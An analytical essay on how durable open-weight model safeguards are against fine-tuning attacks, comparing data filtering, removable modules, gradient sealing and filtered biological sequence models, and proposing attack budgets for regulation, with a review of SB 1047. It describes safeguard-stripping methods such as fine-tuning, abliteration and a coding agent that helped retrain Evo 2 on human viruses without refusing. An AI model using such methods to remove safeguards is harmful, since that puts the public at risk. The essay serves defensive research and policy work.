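The step counts in the table are not comparable because the steps differed in size. The biology scores for TAR and filtering are not comparable either. TAR's developers used the standard WMDP questions, some of which a model can answer by guessing from the options, while O'Brien and colleagues removed many of the guessable questions. The undefended models also started at different scores on the standard questions, about 70% for TAR and just over 50% for filtering.

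Scores for harmful answers measure willingness to help, so they can't be compared with either of these knowledge tests. TAR's results are averages over many attacks, whereas *TamperBench* reports the worst attack on each model. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering is more than ten times as durable as earlier methods, but they left TAR out of the comparison because they considered it expensive and delicate to train, so the finding does not directly measure filtering's advantage over TAR.

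## One hazard domain or the whole model

Removing one subject from a model's training data has held up better against fine-tuning than teaching the model to refuse harmful requests of every kind. Whether any developer can meet a legal durability requirement therefore depends heavily on how broad the requirement is.

Under a domain-specific requirement, a developer must show that attackers cannot recover one named capability, such as help with biological weapons, whatever else they change in the model. A whole-model requirement is broader and has two versions. One requires all the model's safeguards to survive tampering, including its refusals to write scam messages or harass people. The other requires the model to resist harmful retraining in general, even for purposes nobody has listed.

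### What each test measures

| Requirement | What testers measure after an attack | Effect on ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| One capability stays suppressed | Score on a hazard test in that field | Little outside the field, but legitimate work within it suffers |
| All safeguards survive | Share of harmful requests, of every kind, that the model answers | Hinders any retraining that also weakens refusals |
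| The model resists harmful retraining in general | How fast the model learns a varied set of harmful tasks | May hinder all retraining |

A test of all safeguards is harder to pass than a test of one hazard domain because the model has to pass in every category of harm. A model with an 80% chance of passing in each of ten independent categories would pass all ten only 11% of the time. Current models would do much worse, since *TamperBench* attacked 21 models and made all of them comply with harmful requests. For now, requiring all safeguards to survive tampering would effectively ban open release above the threshold.

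Both whole-model versions also threaten ordinary fine-tuning, which is the main reason many people want open weights. Thinking Machines argues that people who do a job know best what AI should do in it, so they should be able to shape their models directly. Some fine-tuning is defensive. The company notes that the winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. OpenAI retrained its own gpt-oss models to classify content under safety policies, a task for which a model that refused to read harmful text would be useless.

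Resisting harmful retraining in general is harder still, because fine-tuning works the same way whatever its purpose. A safeguard that slows training, as SpecDef does, would presumably hinder a hospital as much as a criminal. To hinder only the criminal, the developer has to specify which examples are harmful, and the requirement becomes a list of domains.

### Whether dangerous knowledge can be removed separately

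A domain-specific requirement works only if developers can suppress the hazardous ability without ruining the rest of the model. Thinking Machines hypothesizes that this might be possible in biology, where much of the knowledge consists of particular findings, such as which reagents and conditions make a procedure work. A model learns these findings from specific documents and would struggle to infer them by reasoning, so a developer might be able to withhold the documents without affecting ordinary use. The company calls this an open question. A capable model might work out what the developer removed, and the boundary between dangerous and ordinary knowledge may be too unclear to separate them.

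Anthropic's own filtering experiment gives the hypothesis modest support. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a small language model to score training documents for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They removed documents above a chosen score and trained new models from scratch. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed a third of what the unfiltered model knew beyond chance:

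(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

Filtering caused no significant loss in general knowledge, programming or prose. But the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing, so it had little hazardous knowledge to remove. The researchers also left fine-tuning attacks to future work. The experiment shows that a filter can be selective, but the evidence that filtering is durable comes mainly from *Deep Ignorance*.

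Chen and colleagues also used a much stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to recheck the documents their filter flagged. Sonnet had been the best classifier on artificial test documents, yet models trained with the two-step filter did slightly better on the hazardous questions than models trained with no filter. A regulator should therefore test the finished model rather than rely on the filter's accuracy.

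Several studies have found that filtering removes more capability as models grow. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found this in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. One possible explanation is that a small model's skill in any subject comes mostly from general language patterns, while a large model also learns details found only in specialist text. The trend suggests that this explanation holds up to at least a few billion parameters.

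Data filtering may not work for the largest models. O'Brien, lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, warns that even aggressive filtering will stop working as models improve. A model that reasons well enough can do more with a few documents in its prompt than the small models tested so far.

### Removable modules

Filtering produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A developer that wants to keep a virology model for vetted laboratories and publish a version without virology has to train twice. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe a way to get both from a single training run. Their method, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small group of extra weights for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model:

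1. On general text, the training program updates the general weights.
2. On virology text, the model uses its general weights and the virology module to make predictions. The program always updates the module, but it updates the general weights on only some batches, chosen at random.
3. Before release, the developer deletes the virology module.

Specialist knowledge collects in the module, so deleting the module removes most of it. In the main experiment, an 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language that stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering out its subject, and performance on general text stayed close to normal. The four modules can be kept or deleted in 16 combinations.

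GRAM also tolerates incomplete labelling better than data filtering does. When Roland and colleagues labelled half of the data, the GRAM model predicted text on removed subjects only as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. A filtered model retained more, matching the ordinary model at 85% of its training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which tested an earlier method of this kind, suggests that GRAM does better because unlabelled text on a subject mostly updates the part of the model that already specialises in it.

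Modules would make the durability rule easier to apply than filtering does. Testers could measure the model's unsafeguarded ability by leaving the module in, then attack the version without it.

However, the attack in this study used only about half a million tokens per subject, roughly one six-hundredth of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to restore some of the ability. They also measured only how well models predict text. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model, and that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

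### Why cyber ability is harder to separate

Cyber ability is probably one of the entangled cases. GRAM's cybersecurity module was trained on research papers, while ordinary computer code remained in the general training data. Deleting the module therefore removed knowledge of security research. The experiment did not measure whether the model became worse at hacking.

The hypothesis about documents also fits hacking poorly. Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. No training document could have described them, so the model must have found them by reading and reasoning about code. Programmers need the same skill to repair software. Anthropic says this overlap is one reason its Fable 5 model is hard to safeguard, since the company wants defenders to be able to scan their own code.

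OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss also suggest that hacking ability depends on general ability, since most of the model's failures at hacking came from general weaknesses. A developer can still leave collections of working attacks out of the training data and avoid training for high scores on hacking tests. These steps may lower cyber ability somewhat, but an attacker could rebuild much of it from the model's general programming skill.

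### Gradient sealing

A method from September 2026 aims to make a model learn slowly in one chosen field. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, start from the way training changes a model. Many of a model's internal units act as gates that pass a signal on or block it. How much a training example changes a gate's weights depends on this product:

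*c* × *φ*′(*u*) × *h*

Here *h* is the signal entering the gate, *u* is the gate's level before it opens or closes, and *c* combines the effects of the rest of the network. The derivative *φ*′(*u*) measures how strongly the gate responds to a small change in *u*. When *u* is far below zero, the gate is almost shut and *φ*′(*u*) is close to zero, so the example changes the weights very little.

The developer first fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model on sample text from the hazardous domain and notes which gates open wider. It then trains the original model to keep those gates nearly shut on such text, while also suppressing hazardous answers and preserving ordinary ones.

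Li and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model with questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. After 125 steps of an attack, the protected model scored 34% in biology, compared with 65% for the unprotected model, and 30% in cybersecurity, compared with 44%. The best of eight other methods scored within a point of the protected model in each field. In separate tests on three smaller models, the protected versions learned harmless material almost as well as the unprotected ones.

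The attack ran for only 150 steps, at a single low learning rate. TAR also looked strong at a low rate but failed within about a hundred steps at higher ones, so sealing needs to be tested at higher rates too. An experiment on invented facts about fictional authors gives another reason for caution. Sealing worked fairly well on a 9-billion-parameter model when the defender had trained on the exact text the attacker would use, which a real defender will not know in advance. When the attacker used different facts about the same authors, the protected model scored 93% on a measure of how much text an attacker can extract, slightly worse than the unprotected model's 91%.

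Sealing is a domain-specific safeguard because the developer has to supply samples from the forbidden domain. It therefore does little to justify requiring a model to resist every kind of harmful retraining.

### Biological design models

Some AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of language, and researchers use them to predict the effects of mutations or design new molecules. Dangerous capabilities are hard to isolate in these models because the developer has to divide biology itself into safe and dangerous parts.

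The best-known example is Evo 2. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes training it on 9 trillion DNA base pairs. The model's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, from the training data so that the open model would not help anyone design viruses that infect people. *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that the exclusion made Evo 2 worse at modelling human viruses and predicting their properties.

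Fine-tuning can restore part of the ability with little compute. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on viruses excluded from its original training data. In two trials, after less than one chip-hour of training, the model predicted sequences from a virus species it had never seen about as well as it predicted harmless DNA. Recovery was much weaker for more distantly related viruses, and in one case 2,000 training steps made no significant difference.

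Wei and colleagues also found that filtering had not removed all of the ability. They predicted the effects of mutations in human viruses by fitting a simple formula to the unmodified model's internal signals, and the predictions were about as good as those of a protein model trained without filtering. The predictions were weak in absolute terms, and the researchers do not consider the model a real-world threat. The result is still evidence against clean separation, because Evo 2 had apparently learned something about these viruses from the rest of biology.

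Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 harmful human viruses. They then tested how well it could identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus evade immunity, a virus not among the 110. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model's score rose from about 0.5 to 0.59, while a specialist tool scored about 0.8. On 12 other unseen viruses, the model was not significantly better than a version trained on harmless viruses that infect bacteria.

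None of these Evo 2 studies had an unfiltered version for comparison. Maiwald and colleagues trained matched pairs of protein models, one with viral proteins in its training data and one without, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, especially at larger sizes, but barely affected their predictions for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored average performance at every size.

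| Model size | Computation needed to restore viral prediction, in units of 10¹⁸ operations |
|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 |

These figures are among the first measurements of how durability changes with model size. The largest model in the table was 20 times the size of the smallest and took 32 to 83 times as much computation to restore. This is encouraging for larger models, although each result comes from a single training run. Restoration still cost only $47 to $79 at $4 per chip-hour and, by the usual approximation, used at most 0.4% of the computation used to train the 3-billion-parameter model. Most of the data needed is public, so an attacker would lose little by starting from a filtered model instead of an unprotected one.

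The average drop in performance also hides large differences between viruses. The largest model became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in the family that includes HIV, but almost no worse for the family that includes influenza. A developer could pass a test of average viral ability even if the model kept its most worrying abilities, so a domain test should report results for each major group of viruses separately.

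Black and colleagues note that even durable filtering might hold back vaccine design. A domain-specific requirement would hinder virologists in this way, but a whole-model requirement could also stop people from adapting the model to crops or industrial enzymes.

### The separate compute line for biology

President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. Developers of models above the threshold had to tell the government about their training, their protection of the weights and the results of safety tests, but they did not have to make safeguards durable.

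The lower line made sense for Evo 2. If the largest version, with 40 billion parameters, read each base pair once, its training took about:

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

That is over 20 times the biological threshold but far below 10²⁶, so a general threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed it. Even 10²³ is too high to catch some specialised models. At the $4 per chip-hour used for the protein models, training at the 10²³ limit costs about $330,000. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black estimate in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that training AlphaFold 2, the protein-structure model, could cost as little as $50,000 on modern hardware. The largest model that Maiwald and colleagues trained used about a twentieth of the 10²³ limit.

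The phrase "mainly on biological sequences" also leaves a gap, because a developer could mix sequence data into a larger body of ordinary text. A new rule could count the operations spent on biological sequences, regardless of the model's other training data. It would need a capability test as well, since many models above that threshold would be harmless. Such testing is now rare, and Righetti and colleagues cite a finding that developers ran biosecurity tests in fewer than 2.5% of biological model releases.

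### One model under each design

Model N is a hypothetical general-purpose model, and the danger threshold in each field is 70 points. Without safeguards, and after an attack costing up to $100,000, Model N scores 78 in cybersecurity and 55 in biology.

| Design | What the developer must show | Likely result today |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-specific | The cyber score stays below 70 after the attack | Fails, or passes only after losing much of its programming ability |
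| All safeguards survive | The same, and refusals hold in every field | Fails |
| Resists harmful retraining in general | No harmful training within the budget succeeds | Fails, or becomes hard to fine-tune at all |

The domain-specific design focuses on the field where Model N is dangerous and leaves biologists free to adapt it. Its weakness is that cyber skills overlap with programming. If the developer suppresses the cyber score to 62, a software company that fine-tunes the model on ordinary code might accidentally push the score back above 70, and an attacker could do so on purpose. The test should therefore include training on harmless code. If no safeguard survives that training, the requirement amounts to a ban on publishing Model N, and the regulator should weigh it as one.

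The whole-model designs would also block Model N, but for reasons that have little to do with its danger. A developer could solve the cyber problem and still fail the requirement because someone had removed the model's refusal to write insults.

All three designs can miss an attack that draws on several fields. Righetti and colleagues describe how Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used the coding agent Claude Code to fine-tune Evo 2 on human viruses. The work took a weekend and cost about $760, and the agent never refused. The model got better at predicting the viruses it trained on, but its improvement on unseen viruses was not statistically significant. Published training code helped, and Righetti and colleagues consider the present risk low because other public models already outperform the modified Evo 2.

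Model N could probably do similar work. Its biology score of 55 reflects what it can do alone, and the score might rise to 72 if it could also retrain and operate a biological design model. A cyber safeguard would not prevent this, because retraining a model is ordinary software engineering, not hacking. A whole-model safeguard would not prevent it either, because the attacker can use Model N exactly as its developer published it. Filtering virology out of Model N would achieve little when the design model supplies the biology.

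Testers should therefore define each domain by the harm, not by the subject the model was trained on. A biology test should let the model use and modify the biological tools that an attacker could obtain within the budget. Under that test, Model N would also cross the biology threshold, and its developer would have to show that the model and tools together stay below 70.

The developer may be unable to do that by changing Model N alone. Righetti and colleagues recommend restricting access to the most dangerous biological models and to new pathogen data, and screening DNA orders. Experiments by Maiwald and colleagues support controls on data, because their models learned little about a viral family without data from that family. Such controls would protect less against viruses whose sequences are already public, and a model with Model N's cyber ability could help someone steal the data that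 isn't public.

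## Setting the attack budget for each tier

A regulator can easily write an attack budget of $100,000 into a rule, but the figure is hard to justify. To derive a budget, the regulator has to decide which attackers the tier should stop, estimate how much they can spend, and account for how far their costs will fall over the years the safeguard must last. It also has to compare the budget with the cost of training a similar model from scratch, because no attacker would pay more than that to break a safeguard.

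### What different attackers can spend

Tse and colleagues sort attackers into four types by tools and skills, not by money, but a regulator can assign each type a rough budget. A skilled developer with a single machine might rent eight chips for a month, which costs about $11,500 at $2 per chip-hour. The other amounts in the table are similar assumptions.

| Attacker | Computing assumed | Approximate budget |
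|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | None for changing weights | $0 |
| Skilled developer | 8 chips for a month | $10,000 |
| Professional team | 70 chips for a month | $100,000 |
| Well-resourced actor | 7,000 chips for a month | $10 million |

The attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss, with perhaps seven figures to spend, falls between the last two rows.

An attack budget based on ordinary users, who make up most downloaders, would protect very little, because one capable group can strip a model's safeguards and repost it for everyone else. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had explicitly fine-tuned to lack safeguards.

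If many professional teams could defeat a safeguard, at least one may well do so and publish the result, even if each is unlikely to. With 200 such teams and a 1% chance for each, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%.

Tse and colleagues point out that the largest models need substantial computing power to run as well as to fine-tune, so they expect misuse at the frontier to come mostly from well-resourced actors. This weakens the reposting argument for a model with trillions of weights but doesn't remove it, since a small group can rent the necessary machines for a few days.

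The attack budget should match the strongest group that might plausibly misuse the model or publish a stripped copy, which for most dangerous models is probably a professional team. It need not match a national weapons laboratory, which could outspend any test budget but could also train its own model and would have little reason to give it away. People who post uncensored models probably want fewer refusals, and far fewer of them would go to the trouble of restoring virology knowledge that was filtered out of the training data.

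The attack budget should also depend on the hazard. According to the 2026 essay on biological risk that priced an attack on a filtered model at about $200, someone able to pay for laboratory work may not be put off by another $10,000. If the rest of a biological attack costs $200,000, a safeguard that costs $10,000 to defeat adds only 5%. In cybersecurity, an attacker may need little besides the model, so the same safeguard could make up most of the cost, though a criminal group that expects a large ransom might still pay it.

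### Allowing for falling costs

Attacks get cheaper after a release, so a test needs a larger budget the longer its result has to last. In the essay's version of this rule, *B* is the attacker's budget, *r* the factor by which the cost of an attack falls each year, and *T* the number of years of protection. The circumvention cost today, *C*, must then satisfy:

*C* > *B* × *r*ᵀ

The essay uses two values of *r*, both based on estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Computing power per dollar improves about 1.4-fold a year. Better methods also cut the computing needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year, and the two together make 4.2. To keep out an attacker with $10,000, a safeguard would need the following circumvention cost today:

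| Years of protection | Costs fall 1.4-fold a year | Costs fall 4.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $14,000 | $42,000 |
| 3 | $27,000 | $740,000 |
| 5 | $54,000 | $13 million |

Lengthening the protection from one year to five roughly quadruples the requirement at the lower rate and multiplies it by more than 300 at the higher rate. The choice of *r* can therefore matter more than the choice of attacker.

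The lower rate is a reasonable minimum because every attacker benefits from cheaper chips. The higher rate, 4.2, describes progress in training new models. Some of that progress comes from better designs and pretraining data, which nobody can add to weights that are already published. The only training advances that help an attacker fine-tune those weights are better fine-tuning methods and better data for the attack. By this argument, 4.2 is too high for fine-tuning attacks, though it remains the right figure for training a replacement model.

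Attacks on a particular safeguard also tend to improve in jumps. Qi and colleagues undid much of TAR's protection by changing how the learning rate varied during the attack. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) found in short training runs that inexpensive preparation of the weights could erase the filtered models' measured advantage over unfiltered ones. The $200 starting point may therefore be too high, regardless of how chip prices change.

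The essay warns that its higher rate may not extrapolate cleanly, and faster progress is possible, especially if AI systems speed up AI research. If costs fell tenfold a year, safeguards would have to cost $10 million to circumvent at release to withstand an attacker with $10,000 for three years.

A regulator could measure *r* itself instead of using an existing estimate. It could keep a set of safeguarded models, attack them again each year with the best methods available, and record how much each successful attack cost. Until it had a few years of results, it could use 1.4 as the minimum value of *r* and 4.2 for planning.

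The number of years should depend on what the delay is for. The essay assumes, without arguing for it, that defenders need about three years to put other protections in place. Tamper resistance also stops being useful once someone publishes an equally capable model without safeguards. Leading open models have recently trailed closed ones by months, so three years may be far longer than necessary for a capability that several developers are about to reach. A longer period makes more sense for a capability that only one developer has, or one whose defence is a vaccine that takes years to develop.

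### How durability changes with model size

The $200 estimate applies to a model with about 7 billion parameters, and the models that raise the most concern are much larger. The essay assumes that circumvention cost follows a power law:

*C* = *C*₀ × (*N* / *N*₀)ᵏ

*C*₀ is the known cost of attacking a model with *N*₀ parameters, and *N* is the number of parameters in the new model. The exponent *k* determines how quickly the cost rises with model size. A model 100 times larger costs 100 times as much to attack if *k* is 1 and 10,000 times as much if *k* is 2.

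Starting from $200 at 7 billion parameters, these are the values of *k* needed to keep out a $10,000 attacker for three years:

| Size of new model | *k* needed if costs fall 1.4-fold a year | *k* needed if costs fall 4.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 2.14 | 3.57 |
| 700 billion | 1.07 | 1.78 |
| 7 trillion | 0.71 | 1.19 |

If the true starting cost is nearer $70, the figures for the 700-billion model rise to 1.30 and 2.01.

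The compute needed to train on one token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. So *k* is 1 if an attacker needs the same number of tokens at every model size, higher if larger models need more tokens, and lower if they need fewer. According to the essay, *k* will probably be below 1 for many safeguards, partly because large models may infer missing knowledge from related subjects.

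Some measurements now bear on *k*. Experiments on protein models by Maiwald and colleagues imply a value between about 1.2 and 1.5 for filtering. The newest results for language models come from *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject.

The researchers trained models of four sizes on web text after removing the fifth that a classifier rated most medical. For some models, they also followed every 50 ordinary training steps with one that made the model worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents. This method, called DETER, suppresses medical knowledge during pretraining rather than afterwards. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as a model of the same size trained on unfiltered text.

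The table gives the number of tokens this took. The values of *k* follow from the smallest and largest models, assuming the cost per token is proportional to model size.

| Safeguard | Tokens needed at 113 million parameters | Tokens needed at 1.03 billion parameters | Implied *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 130,000 | 100,000 | 0.9 |
| Filtering, then unlearning after training | 170,000 | 150,000 | 0.9 |
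| Filtering individual tokens | 160,000 | 230,000 | 1.2 |
| Filtering with DETER | 390,000 | 2,090,000 | 1.8 |

Document filtering became slightly easier to undo per token as the models grew. This qualifies the finding in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that filtering works better in larger models. Filtering may remove more of a subject from a large model without making the subject harder to put back.

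By contrast, DETER's largest model, nine times the size of its smallest, cost about 49 times as much to attack. It still did nearly as well as an unfiltered model on general text, although its knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine, declined more.

A steep exponent helps only if the safeguard is expensive enough to break at the size where someone measured it. An exponent of 1.8 is about what the essay's harder case requires for a 700-billion-parameter model, but undoing DETER in the largest model took only about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations by the usual approximation, or roughly two cents of computing. If the trend continued to 700 billion parameters, the cost would be about $2,000.

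These results also call for caution because Glarou and Jaggi trained each model only once. They used weaker suppression and a higher rate of token filtering in the largest model, so the last column mixes the effect of size with a change of settings. The attack's target was also higher for the large model, because a large unfiltered model knows more medicine than a small one. The proposed rule instead uses a fixed danger threshold, which a large model might reach with less training, making the relevant *k* lower. The protein experiments have the same limitation.

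*k* also depends on the method. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured a related quantity, the compute a defender needs to reach a set level of protection against hostile inputs. The compute needed grew with model size to the power 0.60 for spam detection, and 0.35 and 0.40 for two other tasks. Under another training recipe, the models did not reach the target with any amount of compute the researchers tried. They conclude that an exponent depends on the method as well as the risk.

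Model size barely affects some attacks. Kuo and colleagues found that abliteration, which removes refusals without training, needed no more attempts at 8 billion parameters than at 1 billion. A regulator therefore shouldn't extrapolate a large model's durability from small ones. It should use small models to choose promising safeguards and then attack the full-sized model.

### The price of a substitute

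A safeguard cannot add more to an attacker's costs than the price of doing without the model. If training an equivalent from scratch costs *R* today, the best possible safeguard has a circumvention cost of *R*. It can keep out an attacker with budget *B* for *T* years only if:

*B* × *r*ᵀ < *R*

The table shows the largest budget that a perfect safeguard could withstand for three years. The figures are based on a computing price of $2 per chip-hour, except for Evo 2, where they are based on the essay's estimate of the training cost.

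| Model | Cost to train today | Largest budget if costs fall 1.4-fold a year | Largest budget if costs fall 4.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model with 6.9 billion parameters | $32,000 | $12,000 | $430 |
| gpt-oss-120b | $4.2 million | $1.5 million | $57,000 |
| Evo 2 | $10 million | $3.6 million | $135,000 |
| Model trained with 10²⁶ operations | $140 million | $51 million | $1.9 million |

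At the higher rate, an attacker with $10,000 could afford to train a replacement for the smallest model within three years, so no safeguard could keep them out for that long. The higher rate is appropriate here because someone starting from scratch can use every improvement in design and data. For small models, combining a demanding budget with a long period therefore amounts to a ban on release, however good the safeguards are.

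The real ceiling may be lower. The essay notes that training from scratch uses a lot of text unrelated to the misuse, while an attacker may need only the relevant part. Distillation from another model can also be cheaper than ordinary training. If someone has already published an equally capable model without safeguards, the ceiling is close to zero, and testing the next release for durability provides almost no protection.

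Besides money, training a model at scale takes experienced staff, working software and thousands of chips in one place, and few criminal groups have any of these. A safeguard that costs nearly as much to remove as a comparable model costs to train would push attackers towards training, which is harder even if the computing costs are equal.

### Dollars, operations or shares

A law has to choose a unit for the budget and say what it includes.

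A budget in dollars is the most direct measure of what an attacker can afford. But prices vary between suppliers, and a large developer may pay much less for a chip-hour than an outside tester.

A budget stated in operations is easier to check from logs and does not depend on the terms of a rental contract. At $2 per chip-hour and the efficiency assumed for Model M, $100,000 buys about 7.2 × 10²² operations. This figure needs updating as chips get cheaper, because the same money will buy more operations. It also excludes the cost of data and labour.

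A third option is to set the budget as a share of the compute used to train the model. This share is closely related to the ceiling, since 100% is roughly the compute needed to train a model from scratch. It also allows comparisons between models of different sizes. The attack that the filtered models withstood used about 0.06% of their training compute, and the one that undid DETER in the largest model used 0.01%.

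A share of training cost is a poor basis for a legal budget, though, because attackers don't become richer when they choose a larger model. One per cent of the cost of training the filtered model is about $320, which a teenager could afford. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, one per cent is $1.4 million. If a developer distilled a dangerous ability into a small model, that model would face the easiest test even though it would be the cheapest to attack.

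It is probably best to set the budget in dollars and have the regulator publish the equivalent number of operations each year. The budget should cover the whole attack, including failed runs and the search for good settings. A tester with a $10,000 budget could then make nearly 150 attempts of the size that the filtered models withstood, or a few much larger ones.

The regulator should budget for data separately. The testing team should get any publicly available material without a charge against its budget, plus a fixed allowance for buying or creating more. If the regulator instead counted data at the price the tester paid, a test could miss a weakness because the tester spent part of its budget on an expensive dataset that an attacker could have copied.

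Skill is the hardest part of the attack budget to quantify, and AI is making it less important. According to the essay, tamper resistance is largely a matter of cost if the attacker has a capable coding agent.

This blurs the line between the second and third types of attacker. A skilled developer with good agents may soon be able to do what now takes a professional team, though computing would still cost the same. A durability test should let testers use the best agents an attacker could obtain, because amateurs working unaided are becoming rarer.

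### The limit in California's SB 1047

The nearest legal precedent for an attack budget is California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a month later. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million.

The enrolled text of California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer to take reasonable care to build in safeguards before releasing a covered model. The safeguards had to prevent both the model and its "derivatives" from causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

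Someone else's fine-tuning could end this responsibility, because a person who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. Smaller modifications were apparently meant to remain the original developer's responsibility. On that reading, developers had to consider what others might do to their models for up to $10 million, which is a tenth of the minimum training cost and a hundred times the budget assumed above for a professional team.

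The two limits are poorly matched. At $2 per chip-hour, 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost about $42 million, so the operations limit would have been the binding one at first. If hardware improved 1.4-fold a year and nothing else changed, the two limits would meet after a little more than four years.

A more serious drafting problem is that the bill's definition of a fine-tuned derivative, read literally, leaves out the cheap attacks that a durability rule is mainly about. The bill defines a derivative as a copy modified with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the cost of which exceeds $10 million, so the definition includes a $20 million modification but not a $200 one.

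That was probably a mistake. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, summarised an earlier version in which any copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations counted as a derivative, with no mention of cost. Amendments in August added the $10 million figure. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explained that it protected people doing the fine-tuning, because anyone who spent less would not be a "developer" and would have no obligations. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which sponsored the bill. The legal blog Inside Global Tech read the final clause differently, as covering only derivatives fine-tuned with *at least* 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

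The bill would still have covered cheap attacks to some extent. It would have required a developer's safety protocol to describe how its tests assessed the risks of "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, whatever they cost. A court would have had to decide how much this requirement made up for the gap in the definition.

Even with better drafting, SB 1047 would not have tested whether safeguards were durable. It required reasonable care, which a court could judge by comparing a developer's safety protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models. If no company's safeguards survived a $100 attack, a developer could point out that its own were no worse than the rest. The separate ban on releases with an unreasonable risk was stricter, but it did not specify how much tampering the safeguards had to survive.

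The bill contained a version of the retraining ceiling, since it excluded harms that the developer's model had not caused or materially enabled. Calvin gives the example of a malicious actor who could just as easily have made a dangerous model from scratch. The original developer would not be liable in that case. Transformer's *Wiener* reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said developers would not answer for a model that someone else had significantly fine-tuned. The numerical limits were an attempt to define how much fine-tuning was significant.

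A state agency could have revised the limits on operations every year from 2027, but the dollar amounts could rise only with inflation. Calvin presents this as reassurance for small companies, but an attack budget set the same way would increase the original developer's exposure as attack costs fell, without any vote to increase it. If those costs fell 4.2-fold a year, $10 million would buy as much after three years as $740 million buys today.

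Newsom vetoed the bill for other reasons. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. The first objection is about which models trigger the requirements, and a capability test would answer much of it. The second also applies to the attack budget, since the bill does not explain why the limit was $10 million rather than $1 million or $100 million.

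### An illustrative schedule

The table below combines these steps for three tiers to illustrate the method. No law or developer has adopted these tiers, and the budgets come from the assumptions about attackers made above. The last column shows the circumvention cost a safeguard would need on the day of release if that cost falls by a factor of 1.4 to 4.2 each year.

| Tier | What the model can do without safeguards | Attacker to keep out | Budget | Years | Circumvention cost needed |
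|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speeds up work by people who already have relevant training | Skilled developer | $10,000 | 1 | $14,000 to $42,000 |
| 2 | Lets people with basic training create a known threat | Professional team | $100,000 | 2 | $196,000 to $1.8 million |
| 3 | Enables new kinds of threat, or attacks without human help | Well-resourced actor | $10 million | 3 | $27 million to $740 million |

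The Tier 1 attack budget deliberately excludes professional teams, even though one could remove the model's safeguards and repost it. Without safeguards, a Tier 1 model would do less damage than a model at a higher tier, and a tougher test could cost more than the harm it prevented.

Tse and colleagues suggest another way to grade the effort, by comparing a model with the best closed models. A release that exceeds the closed frontier would get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, and one well below it would get a lighter check. This comparison is suited to judging how much new risk a release adds, but it works less well for setting an attack budget, because a model can fall behind the frontier and still be able to help someone make a weapon. Distance from the frontier could reasonably reduce the years of protection required if unprotected models with the same ability are already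 available.

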